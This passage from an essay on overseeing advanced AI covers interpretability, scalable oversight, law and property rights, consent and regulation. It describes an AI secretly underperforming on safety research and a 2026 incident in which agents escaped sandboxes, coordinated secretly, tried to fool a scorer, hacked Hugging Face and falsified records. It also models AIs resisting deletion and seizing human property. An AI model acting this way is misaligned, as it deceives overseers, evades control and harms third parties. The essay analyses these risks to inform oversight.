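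However, Lindsey and colleagues said that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it worked, it captured only part of what the model was doing, and Anthropic said that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. If every 50 words take three hours, a single agent's record of 750,000 words would take 45,000 hours, or about 22 working years. AI can do some of this work, but then the overseer again has to trust an AI's summary.

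Interpretability is therefore most useful for testing a specific suspicion about a particular behaviour. It can't yet give a continuous explanation of why a leading model did what it did over several days.

### Work that gets worse without explanation

An agent might also do a job badly on purpose and not tell anyone. Suppose a company uses a model for AI research and gives it two sets of equally hard coding tasks. The model completes 30% of the tasks described as work to make AI more capable but only 20% of those described as safety research, because it has ethical doubts about some of the safety work and holds back without saying so.

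An overseer could not see this from one failed task. The model fails most tasks under either description, and an invented obstacle can look just like a real one. The gap appears only across many tasks. By the usual statistical standards, she would need roughly 300 independent tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30%.

The model's reasons would be opaque even to an overseer who was watching. She could see every failure without knowing that the model had held back. Its written reasoning might reveal that, but only if it mentioned holding back and the monitor drew the right conclusion.

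An open refusal would be easier to deal with, because the staff would know what was happening and could argue with the model, give the work to someone else or drop it. When the model quietly does bad work, they are left believing that the problem is hard. If the same ratio held for research as a whole, a year of safety work would yield what eight months should have, while work on capabilities was not slowed. A company that uses AI to develop its oversight methods therefore has reason to run such comparisons regularly.

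### Overseers weaker than what they oversee

An overseer may know what an agent did and why, and still not know what will follow. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how an overseer's chances of success change as the system she oversees becomes more capable than she is. They had AI models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it.

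They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. A gap of 400 points means that voters should prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven. Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of that size:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
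| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program that someone has altered to give a wrong answer on one chosen input | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimate of the four games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In all four games, the estimates generally fall as the gap widens.

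Backdoor Code comes closest to opacity of consequences. The overseer sees the whole program except its comments and must work out what the program will do in a case the attacker chose. More capable models won more often as attackers, but mainly because they were better at writing altered programs that worked. Their working programs were no harder to spot than those of less capable models.

The estimates already include a method that many researchers hope will keep people in control. A trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, and if that model passes, it checks the next, and so on up the chain. Each check is easier than having a weak overseer check a much stronger system directly, but every check has to succeed. If four checks each work 90% of the time, the chance that all four work is 66%. Engels and colleagues found that a single check was best in games that favour the opponent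 from the start, because a longer chain only added chances to fail.

These percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the overseers were AI models, the opponents had been told to be devious, and the altered programs were often obvious to human readers. Each game's rules also affect the result, independently of any gap in ability. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, extra ability helped the overseer more than the opponent, so better overseers are worth having. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start. Machine-checked proofs are the extreme case, because a more capable author gains no advantage over the checker.

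They also work out how long control would last if each round of checking carried the same risk of permanent failure. If that risk is *p* and a round takes a time τ, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after

*t* = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − *p*)

With a 1% risk, this comes to 69 rounds, which would take almost six years if a new generation of AI arrives every month, but less than ten weeks if one arrives every day. So a faster takeoff would shorten the time for which overseers could expect to succeed, even if they stayed just as good at each check.

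### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them apart and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

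Some of the test's tasks were impossible, and those agents looked for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that they had a general method for producing the required answers within four hours. But they had read a paper about the test and expected an automatic scorer to disqualify any answer obtained that way. They spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and apparently attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and passed.

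Nobody who saw only the break-in could have guessed this reason. An investigator would have suspected theft first, and then an attempt to steal an answer key. But anyone who had read the agents' written reasoning at the time could have learned why they were attacking. METR reports that the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because they expected it to help the group. They falsified some records of their actions, in what seem to have been small trials, but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning.

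OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how many chances there were to look:

- On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June an alert led staff to agents who were using a message board during the same hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the software service that hosted the board. Staff discovered that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it, and restarted the tests on 7 July.
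- On 8 July agents set up a new board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July another alert prompted an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in.

The responders on 27 June had looked in time, and they understood correctly that the agents were using a shared service as a message board. But they seem not to have appreciated what this could lead to, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the messages' significance. This was partly because the consequences were hard to foresee, since no group of AI agents had done anything like this before. Still, nobody needed superhuman insight to see that agents who were supposed to be isolated should not be talking to each other, and a cautious overseer could have stopped the test for that reason alone.

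After that, the problem was mostly a failure to look at the agents' reasoning. OpenAI says that the monitoring of written reasoning it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this claim after learning what to look for, so the monitor might do less well with something unexpected. Still, the relevant reasoning was legible, and much of it was alarming. Hugging Face didn't need to understand the agents' motives to detect the intrusion. It noticed the intrusion without access to any of their reasoning and cut them off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that they were responsible.

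The investigation afterwards is less reassuring. Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them several million tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which cost about $400,000 in model use. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack itself.

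METR found this help indispensable but unreliable. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some had deliberately given a misleading picture. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board, and at least 96 contained falsified records. METR also can't explain some simple facts, such as why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July.

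METR published a fairly detailed account on 26 August, 46 days after the breach. That is quick for an investigation of this size, and it was possible because the agents had stopped and the models had not changed in the meantime. In a takeoff lasting days, newer systems would already have replaced the ones whose conduct investigators were explaining.

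## 2009 to 2026: law and property rights as protection

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson argued that people could live alongside AIs they did not understand in much the same way as they live alongside strangers. A shopkeeper doesn't know what her customers value or plan, but she serves them anyway, because most of them would rather pay than risk arrest.

Hanson had just attended a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. He asked readers to imagine having to move to another country. You would look for a place where people wanted your skills, sold you things cheaply and didn't rob you, and you would care much less about how they answered a survey on their values. Once robots became vastly more capable than people, the choice would be more like picking a country to retire in. People would have few skills to sell and would live on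 what they owned, so they would mainly need the robots to respect property. Hanson thought that respect could last if the robots used "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they used with people.

If he is right, opacity matters much less. A pensioner abroad can live safely without understanding the country's commercial code, because locals need the same courts that protect her.

### Why the strong might leave the weak alone

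Hanson's readers objected that the robots could kill people and take their property. He replied the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that workers could rob today's retirees but don't. Robbing them would be hard to organise, he argued, and because retirees live among other people, they would hear of the plan early and could resist it or suggest a different victim. Everyone who joined in would also have to fear being next. If short people killed all the tall people, for example, blond people might be the next target.

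*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post that develops Hanson's argument, describes law as a very large group's commitment to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. A plotter has to win over a majority before anybody reports the plot, which is hard whether or not the members are human. But the post acknowledges that retirees are weak evidence, because compassion may protect them more than law does. Groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities, would be a better test. The post includes a guess that law protects even them to some extent, but doesn't examine the history in detail.

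A simple example shows when seizure pays. Suppose that 100 equally rich AIs each own £900, and that people own £10,000 between them. If the AIs take it and divide it equally, each gets £100. Each also spends £20 on organising the seizure and loses £10 in profits from trading with people, which leaves a gain of £70. Against that, each AI has to weigh the chance that the precedent will later cost it everything it owns:

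| Situation | Gain now | Expected later loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of being a later victim | £70 | £90 | −£20 |
| 5% chance | £70 | £45 | +£25 |
| 10% chance, and people have nothing to sell | £80 | £90 | −£10 |
| 1% chance, and each AI owns £9,000 | £70 | £90 | −£20 |
| No chance | £70 | £0 | +£70 |

With these figures, each AI does better by respecting human property as long as it sees at least an 8% chance of being a later victim. It makes little difference that people have nothing left to sell, which supports Hanson's comparison with retirement. Richer AIs are also less likely to seize human property, because they have more to lose for the same gain. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive similarly argues for letting AIs own things because owners have a stake in the legal system. However, the example favours Hanson's argument because it ignores what an AI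 might gain from later seizures.

His answer fails if the AIs can eliminate their fear of being cut out next. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares return to Yudkowsky's earlier objection that AIs could agree among themselves to cut people out. They suggest that several AIs might build a single successor that represented all their goals.

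The AIs might not need anything so exotic if there is an obvious line between machines and people, because each AI could then be fairly confident that the seizures would stop there. European settlers in North America and Australia enforced property law among themselves while they took land from the people who already lived there, and the settlers' own titles did not collapse. The blog post describes a clear dividing line as a major danger and expresses the hope that a wide range of robots, and of mixtures of robot and human, would blur it. Hanson similarly wanted machines to live, work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. If an AI and a pensioner hold shares in the same company, on the same register, it is harder to cancel the pensioner's shares without casting doubt on the AI's.

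Hanson's reassurance applied only if robots gained power gradually and peacefully. In a takeoff lasting days, one system might become stronger than everyone else combined, and it would then need no allies and face no threat from a successor. If the takeoff lasted years and produced many comparable AIs, shared law would be much more likely to protect people. Even then, the AIs' disputes might become too fast or complicated for human courts. The AIs would presumably want quicker judges, and people would be safe only if those judges also heard people's claims.

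### A share of space for everyone

A retiree needs something to live on, and many people own very little. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose giving everybody some capital before human skills lose their value. They expect AI to make the economy grow so fast that investments bring extraordinary returns. If £100 doubled every month, it would be worth £409,600 after a year, but a person who had only her labour might have nothing to invest.

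Their plan comes from Drexler's 1986 book. On "Inheritance Day", every living person would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space, to keep or sell. This would happen only once, so people would provide for later generations from their own shares. Peterson and colleagues think the plan would meet less opposition than redistribution because it would take nothing from current owners.

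Most people would not know how to manage an asteroid, so trustees would hold most of each share and release it gradually, as they do for a child who inherits a fortune. Nobody has worked out what would count as an equal share. Dividing the contents of space among billions of people who want different things is much harder than dividing a cake between two people, where one can cut and the other choose. Peterson and colleagues point to Poland, which gave 27 million people vouchers in investment funds when it privatised state companies.

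A certificate for part of an asteroid is worth something only if several other things are true:

- Computers are secure enough that an intruder can't rewrite the register of owners.
- No single system or state can take everything.
- Somebody can stop thieves physically. Drexler imagined automated defences called "active shields".
- Somebody can reach the asteroid and make use of it, or nobody will pay for a claim to it.

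Peterson and colleagues argue that a formally proved program can stay secure however clever the attacker is, as long as the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Such a program would protect the register of who owns each asteroid, but it wouldn't stop anyone from mining an asteroid they don't own.

Peterson and colleagues also describe a case in which code enforced the wrong result. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a shared digital ledger. Hackers used a bug in the program to take about $60 million. The ledger itself had worked as designed, so participants undid the theft by switching to a new version of Ethereum in which it had not happened. Peterson and colleagues call this a "terrible precedent" because future majorities could override other transactions. The switch rescued investors who couldn't read the code, but they depended on people who could, and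 those people could have used the same power to confiscate the investors' money.

In a takeoff lasting days, only claims and defences that already existed could help, and even those would fail against a single dominant system. Peterson and colleagues think a sudden takeoff is more likely than a slow one. They propose releasing many AIs at once, with different owners, so that none can take over. They argue that anyone able to give the first AI good goals could do this instead. But a developer can work on an AI's goals on its own, whereas a simultaneous release requires it to give up its lead.

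If the takeoff lasted years, shares in space could give everyone a stake in the growth. People could still lose their shares through trades that they accepted but no court understood, and trustees would help only if they could recognise a bad trade. The Sysop that Yudkowsky imagined in 2001 would have handed out similar shares and guarded them itself, whereas this plan needs another way to protect them.

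### Contracts with AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein propose protecting people by giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them, as companies already can. In a 2025 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib said that how AIs treat people will depend partly on how people treat them.

Under present law, a company owns its AI and can delete it. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals, and a replacement would share 80%, the company has good reason to switch. The AI has good reason to resist, since it can't pursue its goals once it is gone. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently:

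| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back brings 1,000 instead of nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

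Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right against deletion helps only for some payoffs. Suppose a one-sided attack on the AI is worth 5,000, and people exploit an obedient AI but leave it 1,500 of that. The AI gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack is worth only 3,999, no such bargain exists, because the AI needs more than 1,000 and that leaves people with less than 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right, because everything it gives the AI comes out of their share.

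Trade is different because it makes both sides better off. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. Each side would have a reason to take what the other delivers and give nothing back if the injured party couldn't sue in court. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. An attack still brings up to 5,000, but it ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, so peace is more profitable than even a successful attack. The two sides couldn't rely on a contract never to attack, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

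This result is fragile because mutual attack remains a stable outcome. A player who expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If peace is worth 6,000 to each side, a player should stay peaceful only if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to attack. People facing an AI whose abilities were rising quickly might easily think an attack was more likely than that.

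Both sides must also expect to trade for a long time. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than earlier ones) and say that including it would generally only require more trades. But if there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading will end, the total gain from trading averages only 3,000, and allowing more trades cannot make cooperation worth as much as a successful attack. For cooperation to be worth more, the chance would have to be below 0.06%.

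People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which means that someone who is better at everything can still gain by leaving less valuable work to others. Suppose an AI's time is worth £1,000 an hour and it needs one minute for a job that takes a person an hour. The AI gains by hiring her for anything up to about £17. If it learns to do the job in six seconds and the value of its time stays the same, the most it will pay falls to £1.67, so trade continues but at a wage nobody could live on. Salib and Goldstein expect AI labour to become valuable enough to keep such trade worthwhile, while Peterson and colleagues expect human skills to be worth almost nothing.

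The model also treats humanity as one player, so it doesn't show who receives the gains. If AIs mostly want computing power, they will trade with people who own computers. Everybody else benefits from the peace but has no bargain of their own to protect them.

Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But none of these groups could become a thousand times stronger in a week, as an AI might in a hard takeoff.

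Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of "moderate power", which stand some chance against humanity but can't be sure of winning. In a takeoff lasting days, an AI might pass through that range in hours. Making 1,667 trades in three days would require one every two and a half minutes, which a machine could manage. But if the AI expected to win safely on the fourth day, it would know roughly when its last trade was coming, and the case for cooperation depends on nobody knowing this. The argument works best when the takeoff lasts years and the two sides stay useful to each other.

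A court that couldn't follow an AI's reasoning could still enforce simple contracts by checking, for example, whether an AI had received the computing time it was promised or whether a vaccine had passed its trials. But courts also enforce contracts against people. If an AI could predict the effects of a bargain far better than the person signing it, it might acquire her property without breaking any law. A judge can sometimes set aside an unfair contract, but only after recognizing that it is unfair.

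### AI that obeys the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and would give AI agents legal duties without rights. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They contrast this with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it isn't worth the risk to their employer.

Suppose an official tells an AI agent to read a critic's private messages without the warrant the law requires. A human employee might refuse or tell a journalist. An AI henchman would obey if it expected to get away with it. A law-following agent would refuse, which would protect the critic even if they never learned of the order.

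O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as injury and negligence. They don't insist on perfect obedience to every law. Their case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, because legal immunities often prevent people from suing the state or its officials afterwards. In such settings, anyone who wanted to use an agent would first have to show that it followed the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, also argue for checking agents before giving them government power.

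Earlier proposals usually translated a few rules into computer code. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so an agent could look up the law, notice when it changed and consult a lawyer about hard cases. The concept of a legal actor without personhood may also be less novel than it sounds. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) finds a parallel in Spain's "entities without legal personality". Which laws agents should follow, and how strictly, is still unsettled. More than forty scholars met to discuss law-following AI in August 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

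It is harder to know whether an agent has really adopted the duty. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude, which decided to pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. A capable henchman would have the same reason to obey the law during testing.

Unlike a court, an AI designed to follow the law applies it at its own speed, before it acts. This makes law-following design more promising than the other proposals if a takeoff lasts days. But the AI would have to keep following the law after every redesign, and the plan would still fail if somebody else launched a more powerful AI that would break the law for them. If a takeoff lasted years, legislatures could close loopholes and regulators could test each new version.

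If courts couldn't follow what the agent did, its own reading of the law would in practice be final. Even an honest reading might not protect people from harms lawmakers never imagined. For example, an agent could buy a region's water rights through thousands of legal purchases, and the residents might not understand what was happening until they had to buy their water from it.

### Who enforces the right

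The holder of a right need not understand what threatens it, just as bank depositors can rely on auditors. A baby can own a house, because a trustee looks after it for her and a court can remove the trustee for stealing. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law protects animals in a similar way, by imposing duties on people. A right to an explanation might help someone challenge a decision herself, but she can be safe without one if a capable enforcer understands enough.

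The enforcer needs a reason to act, as well as knowledge, time and power. Many places have laws against cruelty to animals, but Salib and Goldstein note that mistreatment on factory farms is legal and common. Animals can't vote for different laws or replace the inspectors. If AIs came to write and enforce the law, people might be in a similar position.

In a fast takeoff, an AI might be the only enforcer quick enough to protect people's rights. Those rights would then depend on the AI's builder if the builder could rewrite it, and on the AI's own goals if nobody could. Hanson wanted law to make an AI's values matter less. Law does this for most AIs, because an AI that is deterred by punishment can be safe enough to live beside even if its values are bad. But people still need to be able to trust the AI that enforces the law.

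That is easier than trusting every AI, and people could check some of the enforcer's work. A simple program could confirm that nobody had altered the property register, even if it couldn't judge whether a sale was fair. Rival AIs would also have a reason to check one another if people rewarded each for exposing the others' misconduct, unless they gained more by colluding to cheat people.

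## 2016 to 2026: consent, refusal and the power to stop

People already trust experts they can't check, much as they might have to trust an AI that enforced the law. But a surgeon needs the patient's consent before operating, and that consent can be valid even if the patient knows little about surgery.

Most people who consent to medical research understand only part of it. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam et al., 2015) combined 103 studies. About 76% of participants knew that they could leave the trial at any time, but only 55% could name at least one risk, and 52% understood that chance would decide which treatment they got. Courts don't require full understanding either. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell a patient about any risk that a reasonable person in her position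 would think significant. Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, and her doctor hadn't told her about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. She could have decided what to do about that risk without understanding obstetrics.

A patient also has some protection against what she doesn't understand. She can ask questions, get a second opinion, refuse the treatment, and usually change her mind later. Doctors answer for their mistakes to courts and to professional bodies that can stop them from practising.

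In a takeoff lasting three days, she would lose most of this. The AI could answer everybody's questions at once, but she would struggle to find an independent expert who understood it well enough to give a second opinion. She could refuse a medicine the AI offered, but not the takeoff itself. Changing her mind would be no use if nobody could reverse what had happened. Nobody could give her a figure like Montgomery's 9–10% either, because that figure came from many earlier births and nobody has been through a takeoff before.

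A patient under general anaesthetic can't withdraw consent, so she has to decide beforehand what to allow, and somebody else in the room must be able to stop the surgeon. During a hard takeoff, people would likewise depend on what they had agreed to earlier and on whoever could halt the AI.

### Explanations and human reviewers

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018, is the closest current law comes to a right to refuse a machine's decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects, as the refusal of a loan can. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for a human to step in, give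 their side and contest the decision.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what explanation people can demand when an automated decision affects them. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a copy of the algorithm nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the agency could say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court can examine them and decide how much the customer may see.

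The ruling avoids some of the difficulty of explaining a huge neural network. If the agency tells a customer that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill, she can check whether the bill was hers without following the calculation behind the score. This would help her less against an AI that acted to avoid complaints. Thousands of small changes might each have reversed the decision, and the AI could truthfully mention the one she was least likely to question.

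The EU's AI Act adds two provisions for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people for credit or jobs. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, override them and halt them with a stop button or something similar. It also says overseers should remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear explanation of the AI's part in a decision that significantly affects her, if she thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

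Neither provision gives people much protection yet. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment came into force that postponed most of the high-risk duties in Article 14's chapter to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement among the uses affected. The Act won't take full effect until 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the original timetable also scheduled for August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it may be of little use until the rules for those systems apply.

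Sixteen months is a modest delay for a law, but it is longer than the nine months that *AI 2027* allowed between a superhuman programmer and superintelligence.

These rights also apply only to decisions about a particular person. A company that starts training a model hasn't yet decided anything about the people the model might later harm, so those people have nothing to contest.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

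A right to human review is useful only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the machine. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
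|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A human colleague might have misled them just as badly. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with civil servants, in which people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert.

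Reviewers do sometimes resist wrong recommendations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault had produced wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They had heard from the caller and could look up the family's records, which probably gave them grounds for doubting the score. An overseer whose only information came from the AI would have no such grounds.

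Human review becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as AI improves. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

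Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 5 of the mistakes but also overturns 1% of the correct decisions, which adds about 10 errors and brings the total to about 15. Her review would not be worthwhile if its only purpose were to reduce errors. But she may also be there in case the AI is working against the people it is supposed to serve, and they might reasonably accept a few extra errors for that protection.

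### Opting out, and a universe each

Refusing to use an AI system protects you from its bad advice, but not from what it does elsewhere. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The authorities heard about it in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. If it had, avoiding OpenAI's products would not have protected those patients.

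In *Personal Universes* (2019), Yampolskiy proposes a way to make individual choice much stronger. He suggests that a superintelligence could give each person a simulated universe, as convincing as the real one and arranged according to that person's values, so nobody would have to compromise. Someone who wanted a world without cars could have one without taking away a neighbour's car. People could also visit each other's universes or share one.

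Yampolskiy's proposal solves a problem with the plans of 2001 to 2004, which was how to combine billions of people's conflicting wishes. The AI has to satisfy only one person at a time. The proposal would also protect people from their neighbours' choices, as long as those choices stayed inside the neighbours' own universes.

Yampolskiy's proposal, however, explicitly assumes that somebody has already found a way to learn each person's values. It also needs a superintelligence that wants to provide the universes and keep providing them. All of the universes would run on physical computers, and whoever controlled those computers could alter or switch off every universe at once. A person inside one might have no way to tell that anything had changed. If the simulated inhabitants can feel anything, someone who enjoys cruelty would have real victims, but anyone who wants real friends would have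 to find them outside if the inhabitants feel nothing.

In a hard takeoff, the AI's goals and the protection of the computers would have to be right before anybody chose a universe. People might then have enormous freedom in how they lived, but they would depend completely on a system they hadn't chosen individually and couldn't leave.

### Choosing together

People may be able to refuse a takeoff collectively even if nobody can refuse it alone. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's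 former adviser Susan Rice.

The second condition, public support, is closer to consent than the first. The public might not want a superintelligence even if scientists agreed that it would be controllable. The statement doesn't specify how much support would be enough, or whose. A referendum in the United States would consult about 4% of the people a takeoff would affect. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published with the statement, 64% thought nobody should ever build superhuman AI, or at least not until it was proven safe and controllable, and only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban, and many respondents had probably not thought much about the question, but the gap is large.

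Aguirre, who directs the institute, likewise wants "humanity as a whole" to make any decision to go further. In the meantime he would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI, so that no system could become too powerful or work too fast. He thinks governments could enforce the caps through the handful of companies that make the specialised chips, partly with security features in the chips themselves. Overseers could then make checks that don't require understanding how a model works, such as counting chips. But a fixed cap would allow more powerful AI as software improves. If efficiency triples every year, the same chips do 243 times as much AI work after five years, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

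In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that the bill would make some existing AI illegal. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

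The narrower ban targets what makes a hard takeoff likely and would leave doctors and teachers free to use current models, but it is hard to define. AI already does a large share of the leading companies' programming, so a ban on any AI that helps to build better AI would stop most of their research. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, uses a definition on OpenAI's behalf that covers only AI systems which "independently drive" one generation after another. He says that this isn't happening today and that nobody should attempt it until it is safe. If a law used that definition, a company might avoid it by having one person approve each new generation, even without understanding it. A limit on how often a company may train a successor would be harder to evade, and an inspector could check compliance from the training dates.

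*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease. Everyone now alive will die without far better medicine, so a long delay would also lead to deaths. This is the best argument against waiting for complete certainty, and seriously ill people have particular reason to make it. But an operation endangers only a patient who has consented to it, while a takeoff would endanger everyone, including people who would rather live out their natural lives. A ban would also overrule people, because it would deny the seriously ill a chance they would gladly take. A government could lift the ban later, but that would be too late for those who had already died.

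The most common objection is that rivals won't stop. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that the United States is not going to be "putting on brakes", because it leads China and means to stay ahead. A ban that applied only in America might just change who reached a takeoff first, as Vinge argued in 1993. It could still buy time, particularly if the leader had a long lead or its rivals used American chips.

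Companies could also agree to pause without waiting for governments. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September, but that they might find it hard to agree. Altman also backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down. TechSpot says this helped set off an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law normally protects the public from companies that agree to sell less, and there is no obvious way under it to treat an agreement to be careful differently, which is one reason to put such limits in a statute. Lehane wants Congress to pass mandatory rules, as well as international standards for when development should slow or stop.

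### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has unilaterally paused some of its work more than once. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, it halted research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) on the latest models meant for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

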